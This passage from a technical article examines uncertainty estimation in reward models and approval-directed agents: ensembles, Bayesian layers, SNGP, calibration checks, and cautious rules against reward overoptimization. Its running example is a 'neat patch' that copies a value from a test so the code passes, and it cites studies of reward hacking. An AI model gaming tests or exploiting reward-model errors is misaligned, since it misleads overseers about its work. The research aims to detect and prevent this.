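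Models trained on comparisons do provide a probability, but it predicts how raters would split and doesn't measure how uncertain that prediction is. With $\beta=1$, scores of 7 and 9 imply that 88% of quick raters would prefer the neat patch. The model could produce that same figure from a thousand comparisons of similar patches or by extrapolating from very different ones.

### Ignorance and disagreement

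Let $Q$ be the rating that a randomly chosen quick rater would give an action, and let $\theta$ be the unknown parameters that describe such raters correctly. The variance of $Q$ then splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Q)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\operatorname{Var}(Q\mid\theta)]}_{\text{disagreement}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[Q\mid\theta])}_{\text{epistemic uncertainty}}$$

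Suppose half of all raters give a patch 4 and half give it 10. With ten ratings, the designer can estimate the average only to within about 1 point, and with a thousand, to within about 0.1. But the two groups remain 6 points apart no matter how many raters the designer asks. Researchers call this disagreement aleatoric or irreducible uncertainty.

Whether disagreement is irreducible depends on who answers the query. Quick raters may disagree only because some of them missed a flaw. If the target is one overseer's verdict after three hours, asking that overseer resolves the disagreement, but another hundred quick ratings would not. If the target is the verdict of a group whose members still disagree after three hours, no query removes the disagreement, and the designer needs a rule for combining their views.

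Designers also have to preserve evidence of disagreement when they collect ratings. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual training loss turns a 51% preference and a 99% preference into the same label. They recommend keeping the annotator's confidence and training with a rule such as the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probability and the label.

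Neither part of the variance covers rater error. In the earlier equation $S=V+(Q-V)+(S-Q)$, epistemic uncertainty about quick ratings concerns only the model's error, $S-Q$. Suppose the error variance of 12 for the neat patch consists of 4 from bad extrapolation and 8 from raters' mistakes. Enough quick ratings would remove the 4 but leave the 8. If the score stayed at 9, the weight $k$ would rise from 0.25 to 0.33 and the expected approval from 6.0 to 6.3, still below the plain fix at 6.6.

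*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) estimates disagreement from the variance among annotators and epistemic uncertainty from the variance among an ensemble's value estimates. The method assumes that the gap between measured and true reward is bounded by a function that increases with both. If all the raters and models shared a taste for neat patches, this assumption would fail, because both variances would be close to zero despite a large gap.

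### Why comparisons determine only differences

Comparisons determine values only up to an added constant, so a model trained on them has no fixed zero for its scores. The constant can even differ from one situation to the next. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of action $y$ in situation $x$, adding any amount $s(x)$ leaves every predicted preference unchanged:

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y)+s(x)]-[r(x,y')+s(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)$$

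Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, conclude that uncertainty about a single score is ill-defined when the data consists of comparisons. Comparisons constrain only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score gives a model that fits the data equally well. Even unlimited comparisons would not determine which of these equivalent models training returns. A large spread in an ensemble's scores could therefore reflect real uncertainty or only different zero points among its members.

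Suppose three models give the plain fix scores of 1, 7 and 13, and the neat patch scores of 3, 9 and 15. Each patch's scores have a standard deviation of 6, but every model scores the neat patch exactly 2 higher. Now suppose the plain fix gets 7, 7.5 and 6.5, and the neat patch gets 9, 8 and 10. The standard deviations of the scores fall to 0.5 and 1, but the differences between the patches are now 2, 0.5 and 3.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The second ensemble is therefore more uncertain about which patch to choose.

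The simplest remedy is to compute each model's score difference before measuring the spread. Another is to fix the zero during training. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, does this for its ensembles with a penalty on $(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-))^2$, which pulls the scores of each compared pair towards opposite sides of zero. It calls this step crucial and often overlooked. The problem does not arise when raters give each action a number, because the rating scale sets the zero. However, Xu and colleagues note that good numerical ratings are scarcer than comparisons.

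An agent choosing among actions in one situation needs to know only the differences in approval between them. To judge whether its best action is worth taking, it can include a familiar alternative among the candidates, such as leaving the program unchanged.

### What each method costs

The methods differ mainly in how much of the network they vary, which largely determines how much compute they need. In the table, $K$ is the number of ensemble members or samples, and a full pass is one run of the whole language model.

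| Method | What developers have to train | Work at each evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, separate pretraining | $K$ language models from scratch, then $K$ approval models | $K$ full passes |
| Ensemble, separate fine-tuning | $K$ copies of one pretrained model | $K$ full passes |
| Ensemble of low-rank adapters | $K$ small sets of added weights | $K$ full passes |
| Ensemble of heads on a shared backbone | $K$ small output networks | One full pass and $K$ small ones |
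| Dropout before the final layer | One model | One full pass and $K$ final layers |
| Bayesian last layer | One linear output layer and a matrix | One full pass and a matrix product |
| Gaussian-process head (SNGP) | One model of pairs and a matrix | One full pass per pair and a matrix product |
| Distribution head | One model with several outputs | One full pass |

### Ensembles

If member $k$ of an ensemble predicts a difference $\Delta_k$ between two actions, the ensemble's prediction and its uncertainty are

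$$\bar\Delta=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k,\qquad u=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)^2}$$

The members have to differ for $u$ to be informative. Gleave and Irving started every member from the same pretrained language model, gave each a new random final layer, and fine-tuned the whole network. They also gave each member its own version of the data, in which each comparison was equally likely to be counted twice or left out.

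Designs that use less compute produce less varied scores. With a shared backbone, the language model stays frozen and turns each action into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Several small heads then compute scores from it. If the embedding does not record that a patch copies a value from the test, no head can recover that fact, and their scores will not differ because of it. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps each head near its own random starting point to keep some variety. Other designs include low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions that alter all the layers, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network to imitate an ensemble.

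Pretraining each ensemble member separately allows the most variety, but few developers would pay for it just to get error bars. Gleave and Irving suggest that several smaller pretrained models might work better for this than one large one. Even those models may not vary enough, because *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that shared pretraining data limits the diversity of reward models. The Alignment Forum post *neural uncertainty estimation for alignment* adds that the spread of the members' predictions reflects the modelling choices that varied between them, and omits any uncertainty about the world that each member represents internally.

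Small ensembles also give poor estimates of their own spread. Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of the estimated variance as $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$ for normally distributed scores, which is about 71% with five members. Reducing it to 20% would take 51 members. An agent that compares hundreds of candidates with a five-member ensemble will therefore find some on which the members agree by chance.

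### A Bayesian last layer

A Bayesian last layer computes the spread from a formula instead of a sample. The score is $\theta^\top z$, where $z$ is the action's embedding, and the weights $\theta$ have a normal prior with mean zero and variance $1/\tau$. After training, the posterior is approximately normal around the best-fitting weights, with covariance $H^{-1}$:

$$H=\tau I+\sum_i w_i\,(z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top,\qquad u=\sqrt{(z-z')^\top H^{-1}(z-z')}$$

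The sum runs over the training comparisons, and the weight $w_i$ is largest when the model predicts a nearly even split. This version of $u$ is for the difference between two actions, whereas *RewardUQ* applies the same formula to single embeddings. It also drops the weights, as earlier work did, so that developers can update $H$ with little computation when new comparisons arrive.

Suppose an embedding has two entries, one for tidiness and one for whether the patch copies a value from the test. Let $\tau=1$, leave out the weights, and suppose the data holds a hundred comparisons of patches that differ only by one unit of tidiness. Then $H$ has 101 and 1 on its diagonal. For two patches that differ only by one unit of tidiness, $u$ is 0.10, but for two that differ only in whether they copy the value, it is 1, the same as before training.

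If raters now compare a hundred pairs that differ only in the copied value, the second figure also falls to 0.10. This happens even if they judge those pairs badly, because without the weights $H$ depends only on which pairs they compared, not on their answers. A low $u$ means only that the data contains many comparisons along this direction.

The matrix product takes about $d^2$ multiplications for an embedding of length $d$, or about 17 million when $d$ is 4,096. This is much less computation than a full pass through a model with billions of parameters. But the method treats the embedding as given, so, like heads on a frozen backbone, it misses uncertainty about the embedding itself.

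### Distance from the training data

SNGP, short for spectral-normalized Gaussian process, is designed to make uncertainty grow with distance from the training data. Xu and colleagues apply it to a model that reads the prompt and both candidate responses together and predicts the difference directly, which avoids the problem of the missing zero. Spectral normalization limits how far a layer can stretch its inputs. They apply it to the last block of the network and then pass the final hidden state $h$ through a layer of random cosine features:

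$$\phi(h)=\sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Wh+b),\qquad g(h)=a^\top\phi(h)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are random and stay fixed, $D$ is the number of features (4,096 in their model), and training adjusts the weights $a$ and the network beneath. Nearby hidden states have similar features, while distant ones have features that are almost at right angles. After training, the researchers freeze the model and go through the data once more to compute a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which gives the uncertainty:

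$$\Sigma^{-1}=\tau I+\sum_i\sigma(g_i)\big(1-\sigma(g_i)\big)\phi_i\phi_i^\top,\qquad u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi(h)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(h)}$$

This $\Sigma^{-1}$ has the same form as $H$, with the cosine features in place of embedding differences. The researchers set $\lambda=10$ and $\tau=0.001$. The uncertainty $u$ is close to 1 for pairs like those in training and rises for unfamiliar ones. The model's predicted difference is $g/u$, where $g$ reflects how evenly raters would split and $u$ reflects lack of data. With $g=2$, the predicted preference is 88% when $u=1$ and 80% when $u=1.45$. Dividing by $u$ never changes which response is preferred, so an agent that simply took the preferred response would make the same choices without $u$.

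The extra layer made the model only slightly less accurate. It agreed with the labels on 79.3% of held-out comparisons, compared with 80.1% for an ordinary pairwise model. The bigger drawback for an approval-directed agent is the number of pairs the model has to evaluate. A hundred candidates form 4,950 pairs, and Xu and colleagues evaluate each pair in both orders because the order can affect the answer.

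### Heads that output a distribution

Some approval models predict a range of ratings. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a head that outputs a series of quantiles, such as the rating that 90% of ratings should fall below. For that quantile, the training loss weights an underestimate nine times as heavily as an equal overestimate, which pushes the output to the right level. They use the median as the score.

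They then use conformal prediction, which sets the width of future ranges from past errors, to calibrate the range on held-out rated responses. The quantiles divide the scale into adjacent intervals. For each held-out response, they count how many of these intervals it takes to cover the actual rating, starting from the narrowest block. They choose the smallest number that covers about 90% of the ratings and use it for new responses.

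If new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the resulting range contains the rating at least 90% of the time on average. An agent's search breaks that condition when it finds unusual actions. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shifts during training may make the ranges less reliable. They argue that the ranges widen where data is sparse, but the loss does not force the quantiles apart for a patch unlike any in the data.

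The width also comes largely from disagreement among raters. A patch that half the raters love and half hate gets a wide range even after ten thousand ratings. To separate this disagreement from epistemic uncertainty, a designer can train several distribution heads. The variance of the heads' means estimates epistemic uncertainty, and the average of their variances estimates disagreement.

### How well the estimates track error

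Gleave and Irving ran an early test of whether ensemble uncertainty identifies a language reward model's mistakes, with discouraging results. They used human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, with 92,858 for training. They first tried active learning, which uses the uncertainty estimate to choose which comparisons people should label. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and requested a label for the one that looked most informative, up to a total of 4,096 labels. None of the selection rules, including two based on the ensemble, did significantly better than choosing at random.

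Useless estimates could explain this, but so could a poor selection rule or a dataset in which every comparison is about equally informative. To tell these apart, the researchers trained a reward model on all the data and treated its predictions as the true probabilities. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities, and measured the rank correlation between each ensemble's disagreement and its actual error. The correlation rose from 0.25 with 3 members to at most 0.36 with 42, which corresponds to about 13% of the variance in error.

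The same models were well calibrated in their overall predictions. When they gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, it won about 70% of the time. Good calibration of this kind is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can identify its own errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. An earlier study that trained ensembles for simulated robotics and Atari games found that active learning helped in about three quarters of its tasks. Gleave and Irving tested only one task and models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, and they thought that ensembles with thousands of members might do well enough.

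Xu and colleagues had more success with SNGP and an eight-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 6,766 comparisons and tested it on two benchmarks of reward-model accuracy, RewardBench and RM-Bench. On both, accuracy fell as uncertainty rose, and average uncertainty was higher than on the training data. The p-values were below $10^{-29}$ and $10^{-136}$, but with 2,985 and 11,943 pairs, even a modest relationship would produce very small values. A more practical sign is that sending the most uncertain pairs to a stronger judge raised accuracy more than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

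These results suggest that a modern approval model can partly detect when an input is unlike its training data. They do not show that SNGP is better than an ensemble, because the two studies used different models, tasks and measures of error. Unfamiliar inputs are also only one source of error. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can judge answers correctly despite attractive style, the SNGP model was right 44.9% of the time. This below-chance result suggests a systematic preference for the wrong answer, not just a lack of data.

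*RewardUQ* compared four of the methods (an ensemble of heads on a shared backbone, adapters, dropout and a Bayesian last layer) under the same conditions. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on one of the three training datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods with a frozen backbone improved greatly when they started from a model already tuned for reward modelling. They did worse than adapters and dropout when they started from a general model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence.

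The comparison also shows how a calibration figure can make a method look better than it is. All four methods had errors below 0.01 on a measure of whether their upper and lower bounds were right. That measure penalizes only bounds that are too tight, so a model that always answered "between 0% and 100%" would score perfectly. *RewardUQ* therefore also counts confident mistakes, in which the ranges for two responses do not overlap and the model prefers the wrong one. A useful method makes few confident mistakes while still being confident about many correct answers.

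Pan and colleagues compared more than a dozen methods by each one's error on the half of the test responses where its estimated uncertainty was lowest. On HelpSteer, a dataset of rated chatbot responses, the average absolute error was 0.595 on a random half, 0.509 on the half selected by an ensemble and 0.423 on the half selected by their own method. Part of the gain may come from selecting responses on which raters agree, since those are easier to predict however much data the model has seen. Each method also makes its own predictions, so the figures reflect both the accuracy of those predictions and the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

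Errors can also be biased in one direction. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studied process reward models, which estimate from a partial solution how likely a language model is to reach the right answer. Without calibration, the reward models consistently overestimated the chance of success, especially for weaker language models. Calibration removed most of this bias, but the simpler calibration methods did poorly on competition mathematics problems outside the data they were fitted to. If an approval model had the same bias, an approval-directed agent could not correct it by widening the error bars, because the estimates themselves would be too high.

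### Checking calibration against careful ratings

These studies compare uncertainty with dataset labels or with another model. An approval-directed agent needs uncertainty that tracks how far the approval model's score is from the careful verdict on actions the agent's own search finds. A designer can check this with a few hundred carefully rated actions, extending the double-rated sample described earlier.

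1. Collect about 200 pairs of candidate actions, each pair for the same task, that played no part in training. Draw half of them at random from ordinary candidates. In the other half, pair the candidate the agent's search ranks first with a lower-ranked alternative. Analyse the halves separately, because good results on ordinary pairs can hide bad ones on the pairs that matter most.

2. Record the predicted difference $\hat\Delta$ and its uncertainty $u$ for each pair. Then have careful raters judge both actions under the conditions that define the target, without seeing the scores. Have them repeat about 40 pairs. Half the average squared change between the two attempts estimates $s^2$, the noise variance in a careful difference.

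3. Put predictions and ratings on one scale. A model trained on comparisons predicts differences in log-odds, while the raters answer in points, so the designer has to fit a conversion factor and apply it to $u$ as well. The $u$ from SNGP starts at 1 and is not a standard deviation. For that method, sort the pairs into groups by $u$ and use the typical error in each group instead.

4. Compute the rank correlation between $u$ and the size of the error. With 100 pairs its standard error is about 0.1, so a correlation of 0.36 would be convincing and one of 0.15 would not. If there is no clear correlation, multiplying $u$ by a constant cannot help, and the designer needs a different method or more varied models.

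5. For each pair with careful difference $\Delta$, compute $(\Delta-\hat\Delta)/\sqrt{u^2+s^2}$. These values should average about 0, and their squares should average about 1. If the squares average 9 and $s$ is small, the errors are three times as large as $u$ implies, and the designer can triple it. An average far from 0 for one type of action, such as patches that copy a value from the test, indicates a bias to subtract from the prediction. Fit any correction on half the pairs and test it on the rest.

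6. Take the 50 pairs with the lowest uncertainty and count those in which the careful verdict reverses the model's preference. Even with no reversals, the true rate could be as high as 6% at 95% confidence. Read every reversal, because several of the same type suggest a mistake that $u$ does not register.

7. Repeat the check on the top-ranked pairs with the search set to compare 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates. If the errors grow faster than $u$ does, the estimate holds only up to a certain search pressure, and the designer should keep the agent below it.

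## Choosing an action without asking

Once the agent has a posterior, it needs a rule for acting on it when it can't ask anyone or collect more ratings. The obvious rule is to take the action with the highest expected idealized approval. If $D$ is the set of ratings so far and $V_a$ is the idealized approval of action $a$, the agent chooses

$$a^{*}=\operatorname{argmax}_a\,m(a),\qquad m(a)=\mathbb{E}[V_a\mid D]$$

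This choice depends only on the posterior mean $m(a)$. An agent with no notion of uncertainty would make the same choice if its approval model output $m(a)$. Considering many candidate accounts of what the overseer wants makes no difference, because the probability-weighted average of their value functions is itself a single value function.

Treating scores as evidence therefore improves this agent's estimate of idealized approval but does not by itself change its choice. Suppose idealized approval has the prior used for the patches, with mean 5 and variance 4, and every score has an error variance of 1. The highest score among 100 candidates then averages about 10.6 (the normal model allows scores above 10), but that candidate's idealized approval averages only about 9.5. An agent that trusts the score overestimates approval by about a point, while an agent that uses the posterior mean is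 right on average. Both choose the same candidate, because equal error variances leave the ranking unchanged. The choice changes only when some scores are less reliable than others, or when the agent knows the direction of their errors.

Stuart Armstrong makes a similar point in *All I know is Goodhart* (2019). Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize for it. We can write idealized approval as $V=S+W$, where $S$ is the score and $W$ is the unknown gap. If $W$ is as likely to take any form as its exact opposite, its expected value is zero, so the agent still maximizes $S$.

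Armstrong then adds one fact, that pushing the score to its maximum leaves things worse than some default behaviour. Let $\pi_0$ be the default and $\pi_S$ the behaviour with the highest score. The gap must now satisfy

$$W(\pi_0)-W(\pi_S)>S(\pi_S)-S(\pi_0)\ge 0$$

The possible gaps no longer cancel, so the agent no longer maximizes only the score. A more capable agent can reach a higher $S(\pi_S)$, which tightens the restriction. A commenter on the post objected that the inequality rules out very little, because the agent can find a different behaviour with a high score and a similar fault. For example, an agent that knew only that the neat patch was overrated could submit a patch that looks up February 2024 in a table.

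### When the average is already cautious

An agent that maximizes expected value can still behave cautiously if its candidate value functions penalize neglect heavily enough. Armstrong argued for this approach in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018). In his example, an agent has 1,000 units to invest in 1,005 variables, all starting at zero. It knows that people care about five particular variables and 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. Investing $x$ units raises a variable to $\sqrt{x}$. If the agent maximizes the average of the five known variables, it puts 200 units into each, raising each to about 14, and ignores the rest.

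Suppose the agent's goal is instead the average of whichever of the 105 variables people care about. The agent can't compute this average, but it can compute its expected value. If all the variables are equally easy to raise, it invests about 67 units in each known variable and two thirds of a unit in each unknown one, giving values of about 8.2 and 0.8. Armstrong also makes some variables "stiff", meaning they need 40 times the investment. The agent leaves these close to zero, although people probably care about some of them.

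In a third version, the goal is the lowest of the 105 variables, which represents the idea that losing any one of them would ruin the outcome. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that people care about none of those 40 is only about 1.4%, so the agent has to raise nearly all the variables, including the stiff ones. It is still maximizing an expected value, but the value function now penalizes neglecting any of them.

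The same thing can happen with the patches. Suppose there is a 70% chance that careful reviewers want only tidy code that passes the test, in which case they would give the neat patch 9 and the plain fix 7. There is a 30% chance that they also require correct answers for other years. If failing this requirement lowers the neat patch to 6, its expected approval is 8.1 and the agent submits it. If failing lowers it to 1, its expected approval is 6.6 and the agent submits the plain fix, which gets 7. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so the agent's choice changes because of the size of the possible loss.

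Armstrong's argument depends on having the right candidates. If none of them covers other years, the neat patch scores best under all of them. He acknowledges that his example gives the agent a complete list of variables, all of which are better when higher. In a later post, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), he adds that the agent must know which variables are merely desirable, which are necessary, and which are disastrous when they go negative. Putting a variable in the wrong category can be as harmful as leaving it out, but misjudging how many variables of each kind matter usually has a small effect.

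Alignment researcher Abram Demski objected in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) that a weighted average of slightly wrong value functions is just another slightly wrong value function. It might withstand a harder search before failing, but he saw no reason to expect it to withstand an arbitrarily hard one. Bayesian guarantees usually assume that one of the candidate value functions is correct. Learning from past errors can correct estimates in familiar cases, but it gives little protection at extreme values, which the agent has rarely seen and a hard search tends to find.

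Demski also argued that including the correct value function may not be enough. If its probability is below one half, the agent might sacrifice it entirely to satisfy the others. He gave the example of an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should make paperclips or staples. If an object that serves as both is less efficient to make, the agent makes only one of the two. Armstrong replied that this happens when value is roughly proportional to resources, and that steep losses from missing something important would limit the damage. He agreed that the correct function has to be among the candidates, and Demski agreed that the extra information helps, but neither claimed that it fully solves the problem.

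Armstrong's argument is persuasive where designers already know what careful reviewers consider unacceptable. Those designers should put that knowledge into the candidates before they add any general rule of caution. But an approval model trained on quick ratings may contain no candidate in which the neat patch fails badly. A designer who suspects that the posterior is wrong in this way has a separate reason to be cautious.

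### Three ways to combine an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn an ensemble's scores $R_1,\dots,R_K$ for an action into one score:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1K\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{penalized}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1K\sum_i(R_i-R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

A single member with a very high score can raise the mean, so the mean is not a cautious rule. The worst member's score is too high only if every member overestimates the action. The third rule subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance from the mean, so it lowers an action's score more when the members disagree more about it. Coste and colleagues consider it an advantage that the worst-member rule has no setting to tune, but the size of the ensemble acts as one. For normally distributed scores, the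 lowest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.5 below.

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from a single principle. They imagine an adversary who can replace the agent's posterior $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$ but pays a cost for changing it. The cost is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The agent gives the action the lowest value the adversary can achieve, including the cost:

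$$\tilde r=\inf_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

The adversary does best by shifting probability towards low ratings, with $Q^{*}(r)\propto p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$. Substituting this into the expression cancels the two terms in $\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r]$ and leaves

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\cdots$$

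where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the posterior mean and variance, and $\kappa_3$ measures asymmetry. When $\beta$ is very large, changing the distribution costs too much and $\tilde r$ approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary can move all the probability to the lowest score, which gives the worst-member rule. If the posterior is normal, the terms after the variance are all zero, so the result is exactly the penalized mean with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

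The caution comes from the adversary. Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation without one. It assumes that the probability that an action is optimal rises exponentially with its reward. Averaging that probability over the uncertainty gives $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, or $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ for a normal posterior. The variance term is now positive, so uncertainty makes an action more attractive, and a designer who wants caution has to add it.

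The rules treat an action differently when the models in the ensemble disagree about it. Suppose eight models give an action 9 and two give it 3. The mean is 7.8, the worst score is 3, and the variance is 5.76.

| $\beta$ | Exact value, $-\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$ | Variance penalty, $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

At $\beta=0.5$, the variance penalty gives a value below every score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify it. They still recommend the penalty as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is biased upwards in small samples and a single low score can dominate it. They also set $\beta$ equal to the coefficient that limits how far training moves a language model from its starting point. This avoids choosing a second number,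 but they acknowledge that the two have different purposes and need not be equal.

### The penalty applied to the patches

In the February example, the posterior variance was 0.8 for the plain fix and 3 for the neat patch. With $\beta=1$, the penalty is half the variance.

| Patch | Posterior mean | Penalized value | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fix | 6.6 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Neat patch | 6.0 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
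| Neat patch, uncertainty underestimated | 8.2 | 7.8 | 8.6 |

The plain fix already had the higher mean, so the penalty only increases its lead. The optimistic rule would submit the neat patch. The plain fix wins when the designer's error variance for the neat patch is above 6 without the penalty, or above 3.5 with it. At an error variance of 5, for example, the neat patch has a posterior mean of 6.8 and would win on expected approval, but its penalized value is 5.7, so it loses to the plain fix. The penalty therefore makes the agent safer if the designer has somewhat underestimated how unreliable the score is.

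In the bottom row, the designer badly underestimates the error variance, setting it to 1. The penalty then lowers the neat patch's value by only 0.4, the same as for the plain fix, and the neat patch is chosen by 7.8 to 6.2. Because both actions have a variance of 0.8, a stronger penalty would lower their values equally and never change the choice.

### Ensembles against overoptimization

Coste and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to use ensembles against overoptimization in tuning language models with RLHF. Overoptimization means that a model's score on the learned reward keeps rising while its true quality falls. To measure true quality on a large scale, they used Gao and colleagues' method of replacing human raters with a large "gold" reward model. Their gold model, which had seven billion parameters, scored two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and they trained smaller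 reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on the resulting preferences. In many experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and used the same data, but differed in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data.

They first tested best-of-$n$ selection, in which a program generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. They increased $n$ up to 12,500 for each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours of GPU time. The worst-member rule and the variance penalty led to no overoptimization, with or without flipped labels, but using the mean led to overoptimization when labels were flipped. All three rules produced higher final gold scores than the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with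 flipped ones. Much of the gain therefore came from combining several models, while the worst-member rule and the variance penalty prevented the later decline.

The second test used reinforcement learning to train a language model for 3,000 steps. On their own, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Combined with a small penalty of 0.01 for moving away from the starting model, they prevented it without a noticeable loss in quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and that larger penalty substantially reduced the gold score. With flipped labels, the variance among the ensemble's scores rose about 2.5-fold when training maximized the mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. This suggests that the variance penalty steered training away from responses on which the members disagreed, as intended.

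Four members did noticeably better than three, and a fifth added little. Most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked, and the benefits persisted with larger reward models and more data. A follow-up paper, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), reports similar gold scores for three output heads on one shared model and for three separate models. The reward model had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Sharing most of the network can therefore be enough, even though it makes the members less varied.

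For an approval-directed agent, the main weakness of these experiments is the synthetic rater. The gold model both produced the training labels and judged the results, so its judgments were correct by definition. In the equation $S=V+(Q-V)+(S-Q)$, this removes systematic rater error, $Q-V$, and leaves only the approval model's error in predicting ratings, $S-Q$. The flipped labels were random, so they could not create a shared preference for something like neat patches. Coste and colleagues provide strong evidence that caution reduces the exploitation of one model's mistakes, at least at the scales they tested. They also say that later work should repeat the study with other data, larger models, and reward models retrained along the way.

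### Caution at the moment of selection

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) use a penalty that needs no ensemble. They train a small network on typical responses from a language model to predict the internal features that a reward model computes for each response. The network's prediction error is larger for responses unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward model's score. This adds about as much computation as running the reward model again.

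They tested this with a three-billion-parameter language model on problems with known answers, so scoring did not depend on another model. They trained the small network only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best number of candidates and at 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | With the penalty | Prediction error alone |
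|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the best result. On the other two sets, choosing the response with the lowest prediction error alone worked better than combining that error with the reward model's score. BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, was the furthest from the training problems, and accuracy there still fell by 7.5 points with the penalty. These results suggest that the reward model was unreliable on unfamiliar problems and that the penalty helped partly by reducing the model's influence. They are less clear evidence that the penalty can distinguish good scores from inflated ones.

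The strength of the penalty mattered more than in Coste and colleagues' study. On GSM8K with 512 candidates, accuracy was 72.5% when the penalty had a fifth of the total weight and 81.0% when it had four fifths. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network gave an accuracy of at most 74.9%. Yu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified linear setting, their method beats ordinary best-of-$n$ selection by an amount that grows with the number of candidates. They describe the proof's assumptions as fairly strong.

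Another approach is to rely less on the highest score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robot-control models that propose several actions and use a learned verifier to choose one. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured actions the verifier had overrated. The researchers tried choosing at random among 75 candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely, so that one inflated score would not determine the choice by itself. Too much randomness wasted useful information in the scores, but favouring high scores too strongly led to choices based on the verifier's errors. No single level of randomness was best for both safety and task success under every type of verifier error, and the researchers call the improvement modest.

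Researchers have also built the worst-member rule into training methods that have no separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) works with language models trained directly on preferences, whose probabilities imply a reward for each response. It trains several models on different parts of the data. To give their implied rewards a common zero, it subtracts each model's average reward on same-prompt data that the model did not train on. It then takes the lowest of the adjusted rewards.

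### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha's discounting method divides an action's expected value instead of subtracting from it. If $\mu$ is the ensemble's average estimate, $\sigma_m$ the disagreement among its members and $\sigma_h$ the disagreement among annotators, the agent chooses the action with the highest

$$J=\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(a\,\sigma_m+b\,\sigma_h)}$$

where $\lambda$, $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the discount. In one experiment, an agent moved around a small grid with a trap that gave a tempting reward but counted against the true goal. An ordinary learning agent entered the trap about 16 times per episode late in training. Agents that estimated uncertainty but did not use it to discount rewards still entered it about 14 times. With discounting, the figure fell to about 4 using model disagreement alone, 9 using annotator disagreement alone and almost zero using both.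 This is a direct test of the point about expected approval, since the estimate helped very little until a rule of caution used it.

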